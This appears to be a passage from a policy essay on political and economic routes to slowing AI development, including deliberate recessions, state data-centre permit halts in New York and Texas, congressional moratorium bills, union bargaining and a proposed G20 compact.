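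The courts might not stop the Federal Reserve from causing a recession. In *Raichle v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1929), a federal appeals court refused to review the Fed's rate decisions, and judges have mostly stayed out of monetary policy since. Congress is a stronger check, because the Fed's chair testifies there twice a year and lawmakers can rewrite the Fed's mandate at any time. Congress could also cause a recession by raising taxes or cutting spending. It would need no special reason to do so, but its members have to face voters.

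Voters tend to punish the party in power for a weak economy. In November 1982, at the end of Volcker's recession, Republicans lost 26 House seats. Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, estimates from a century of presidential elections that one extra percentage point of growth per person in the first nine months of an election year adds about two-thirds of a point to the incumbent party's share of the vote. If growth were four points lower, as in the first year of the reference recession, the party would lose about 2.7 points. That would shift the margin between the two parties by more than five points, more than the popular-vote margin in every presidential election since 2000 except 2008.

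Fair's estimate is based on a few dozen elections, and the timing of a recession matters a great deal. Ronald Reagan won 49 states in 1984 partly because the recession was over and the economy was growing fast, so a government might survive a recession early in its term.

Volcker also had a visible reason for raising rates, since consumer prices rose by more than 13% in 1980. Even so, builders mailed him lumber they couldn't use, and farmers blockaded the Fed's headquarters with tractors. A car worker who lost their job so that a California laboratory would finish its next model six weeks late would have much less reason to accept the slowdown. The people who gain from high rates, mainly savers, don't organize in support of recessions.

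The political damage could go beyond one election. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Government majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and street protests became more common. The economists did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after severe downturns without a financial crisis.

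So a deliberate recession would probably not have these effects if the banks stayed sound. But a central bank that raises rates by five points can't be sure that they will, especially since so much recent AI investment was paid for with debt.

### Accepting a recession and seeking one

In November 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders came closer than any other politician to endorsing a recession to stop AI. Tangermann (2026) reports the exchange, from the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*. Told that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would send the US economy into "an immediate recession", Sanders replied, "Maybe they should have thought about that" before investing so heavily in a technology whose own developers call it dangerous.

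The headline of Bolt (2026), *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, slightly overstates what Sanders said. He agreed that AI has a large effect on the economy, but in the quoted exchange he did not say whether a halt would cause a recession. The interviewer's premise is also doubtful, since a halt would probably cause a recession only if share prices crashed too.

Sanders was willing to accept a recession as a side effect of the halt, but he didn't want one. A supporter of the halt would welcome rate cuts and other measures to save jobs, but those measures would defeat the purpose of a deliberate recession.

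This difference also affects who would support each measure. A senator can ask construction workers to support a targeted halt and promise them other work, but nobody can make that promise about a recession, because it would slow AI development by reducing work across the economy.

### Who has the power

American law divides the power to impose targeted controls among several bodies.

| Measure | Who could order it in the United States | Who would lose | Who would gain |
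|---|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The Fed | Borrowers, builders, people who lose their jobs | Savers |
| Chip tariff | The president, on national-security grounds, or Congress | Data-centre owners, buyers of electronics | American chip factories |
| Data-centre halt | States and towns through permits, or Congress for the whole country | Developers, building workers | Neighbours, owners of existing data centres |
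| Cap on training or research compute | Congress | Leading labs and their investors | Labs that are behind |
| Licence for a model | Congress, though the Commerce Department has come close using its export powers | Small developers | Large developers |
| Chip export controls | The Commerce Department | Chipmakers, foreign labs | American labs |
| International halt | The president and two-thirds of the Senate, with foreign governments | Frontier labs everywhere | Firms that sell services based on existing models |

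The measures best suited to the danger, caps on compute and licences to train, are also the ones that most clearly need a new law. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report very large training runs. But a reporting requirement is much weaker than a limit, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

There is some public support for such a law. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, and respondents risked nothing by agreeing with it. Still, the question was about the danger itself, which most polls about data centres don't mention. The 1,200 AI-company employees who asked the government for tools to slow AI are a smaller group,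 but they have more to lose than the people polled.

### New York and Texas

States and towns have moved much faster than Congress because they already issue the permits that data centres need. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide halt, which stops state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul has said it will last about a year, but according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order has no fixed deadline and ends when officials complete a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

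The halt has several gaps. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, projects whose state applications were already complete can go ahead, towns can still issue local permits, and centres used mainly for research, teaching, medicine or manufacturing are exempt. Even so, the amount of planned computing is large. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State* reports that in May developers were waiting to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, though developers often apply for more sites than they intend to build on.

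New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. In July the Rockland County Business Journal expected Hochul to veto it. In early December the bill had not yet reached her (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

Texas matters more because a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is due there, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton (2026) cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Governor Greg Abbott, who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" a year earlier, ordered a pause in two stages before the November election. In August he stopped new large data centres from connecting to the grid until officials had audited them. That could have delayed about 300 projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered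 a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data centres until the audits were complete, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*.

The permit pause did not work well even while it was in force. Campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Some construction permits had gone through an automated filing system. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and went back to paper applications.

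Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it the day after the vote. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that Abbott's office cleared the agency on 13 November to resume approvals, before the grid operator had published its findings. One of the first approvals was for a gas-fired power station to serve a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

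The permit pause had lasted 53 days. Even if it had stopped all work on a quarter of the country's planned building, the loss would have equaled about 13 days of national construction. The real loss was surely smaller, since builders could keep working at sites that already had permits.

Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on all new permits until the legislature passes protections for Texans. She takes office on 19 January 2027, and as governor she can replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the agencies. New laws generally would not take effect until 1 September, so a moratorium lasting until then would run for about seven months. Since winning, however, she has told businesses that she doesn't hate data centres, only the way they take advantage of Texas. Announcing a halt also gives developers a reason to seek permits before it starts, and analysts at TD Cowen described Abbott's last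 weeks as a "lame-duck-permitting push".

### The fight in Congress

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres nationwide, but it had few supporters at first. In June Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, endorsed a federal halt, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, did not endorse it (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The House passed a different bill by a large majority, which would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the full cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

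The election made the halt more popular in Congress. On 17 November a group of House Democrats, including two newly elected ones, called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump wants more data centres and can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a national halt is unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029 unless many Republicans change their minds.

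Voters seem much more willing than their representatives to restrict data centres. Mesa reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and the side favouring restrictions or opposing development won 40. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In March, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area.

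These results probably overstate support for a national halt. Towns hold such votes where residents are already fighting a project, and many people who object to a data centre near their homes would accept one elsewhere. The NBC question also doesn't show what voters wanted done about AI.

The opposition is smaller but better organised. In *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, a lobbyist told Long and Webb (2026) that developers worry less about New York than about the precedent. In March, technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to supply or pay for their own power. Most Republicans prefer the pledge to a halt, as do some Democrats. Josh Gottheimer, who helps lead the House Democrats' group on AI, told Long and Webb that a halt would "hand AI over to China".

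Building unions oppose a halt because their members would lose work. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that these unions and construction trade groups have threatened to withdraw support from candidates who block projects. That threat matters most to Democrats, who rely on union support and are the main party calling for a halt.

### Pausing to bargain

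Jared Bernstein, the former Biden adviser, and Ron Bloom, who helped run the rescue of the American car industry in 2009, want to use a pause to make a deal. Developers would get their data centres, and in return they would:

- sign agreements with building unions that fix pay and conditions before work begins and rule out strikes;
- give nearby communities cheaper electricity and water and money for schools, with penalties for breaking the agreement;
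- gradually buy more of their equipment from American factories.

This could win over the unions, and it fits what most opponents of data centres are asking for. Bernstein and Bloom also want the deal to be part of a wider settlement with comprehensive AI safety rules. A government that controls permits has something valuable to trade, but states control most of the permits, and rules for frontier labs would work best if Congress wrote them. A governor who demanded outside safety auditors in every lab might lose the data centre to another state.

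The third part of the deal would also make a later halt more expensive. According to Bernstein and Bloom, the United States imports well over 95% of the servers it installs, which is the main reason a halt would do so little damage to American GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of AI investment is imported. If that share fell to half, stopping the investment would remove twice as much domestic production.

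### Popular rules that miss the danger

Bernstein and Bloom think that opposition to data centres is partly "a proxy for the fight over AI itself", including fear of job losses and distrust of technology billionaires. In WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, Sanders similarly describes opponents of all political views who worry about their children's jobs and their privacy. He also wants to slow AI himself. *‘Slow this thing down’*, from his Senate office, quotes him calling for a moratorium to "slow down the revolution", and he told Long and Webb that the country needed time to understand "existential threats as well". The halt in his bill would last until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

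The conditions for ending the state halts are quite different. Hinojosa wants union labour, an end to secret agreements and tax breaks, proof that households won't pay more for power or water, and a say for local people. A company could meet all of these conditions by building its own power station and hiring union electricians, and then train any model it liked. This would satisfy voters but leave the risk of losing control of AI unchanged.

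The thresholds don't match the risk either. If an AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre just below New York's 50-megawatt limit could run about 35,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could take less than a day to complete a training run above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

A halt on data-centre permits means less compute, even if voters support it for reasons other than AI risk. But support that depends on high electricity bills will fade if bills come down, and the halt could then end in the middle of felipecalerof's critical window. Campaigners who care mainly about catastrophe would do better to ask for safety conditions while the permits are still on hold.

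### Whether a crash would help

Some campaigners think a financial crash would give them a better opportunity than an election. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an online post written while OpenAI was raising money at a $300 billion valuation, argues that labs short of money would struggle to fight off restrictions and that the public would be furious about the waste. The writer prefers acting during a crash to waiting for an AI accident, because an accident bad enough to convince people might mean that models were already very powerful.

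The writer concedes that a crash would make people ridicule warnings about powerful AI. Someone who has just watched AI companies lose a fortune won't easily believe that their products could take over the world. This doubt would be mistaken, since a company can go bankrupt while its models keep improving, but people who had spent years predicting rapid progress would look as though they had fallen for the bubble. The writer proposes building a movement around other complaints, such as those of artists, privacy campaigners and religious groups. Its members, like those of the data-centre coalition, might settle for rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

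Several commenters doubted that a crash would weaken the labs much. Labs can quickly cut their spending on training, and existing data centres would rent out their chips cheaply. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft might buy it. The writer agreed that cheap chips could even help researchers find more efficient methods.

Earlier crashes led to new laws, but those laws dealt with whatever had cost people money. Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the fraud at Enron, and banking rules in 2010, after the financial crisis. It did not respond to the dot-com crash by restricting the internet. After an AI crash, rules on debt and honest accounting seem much more likely than a cap on training runs. The findings of Funke and colleagues are also discouraging, because a divided parliament with a small majority will find it harder to pass any difficult law.

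Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, would rely on workers' anger instead. They argue that if AI replaces workers quickly enough, labour movements around the world could force governments to ban frontier research. In the short run, this might mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, because "workers need to feel the pain". Unlike Sanders, they would use the economic harm as a means to a ban. They call the strategy ethically dubious, though better than letting AI accidents happen, since society already lets firms replace workers with machines.

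They also list serious dangers, including an authoritarian backlash and an increase in skilled, unemployed people willing to misuse AI. The plan might also fail if the public learned that some protest organisers had allies who were deliberately making the job losses worse. An ordinary recession would be even less useful, because people who lost their jobs would blame the Fed or the president rather than AI.

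### Other countries

Every measure in the table except an international halt applies only to people and companies subject to American law. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

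None of these limits compute or the pace of development, though independent checks would make such limits easier to enforce later. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so each government would have to pass its own laws, which Britain itself has not done. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first. The G20 includes the United States and China but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

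A recession is a poor basis for an international agreement to slow AI, because a recession in the United States would not oblige any other country to slow its own AI. If the United States raised interest rates to cause one, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have to raise theirs too, because they peg their currencies to the dollar, but both can pay for AI with oil money. China would not have to follow, because it sets its own rates.

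The United States could pass a cap on compute that took effect only when China adopted the same limit, and inspectors could then check chips and data centres in both countries. Each country could then copy the other's restraint, which is what makes holding back a stable choice in Grace's game. A recession can't work this way, because if two governments promised each other one and one country's economy kept growing, its government could always claim that it had tried and that the economy had done better than expected.
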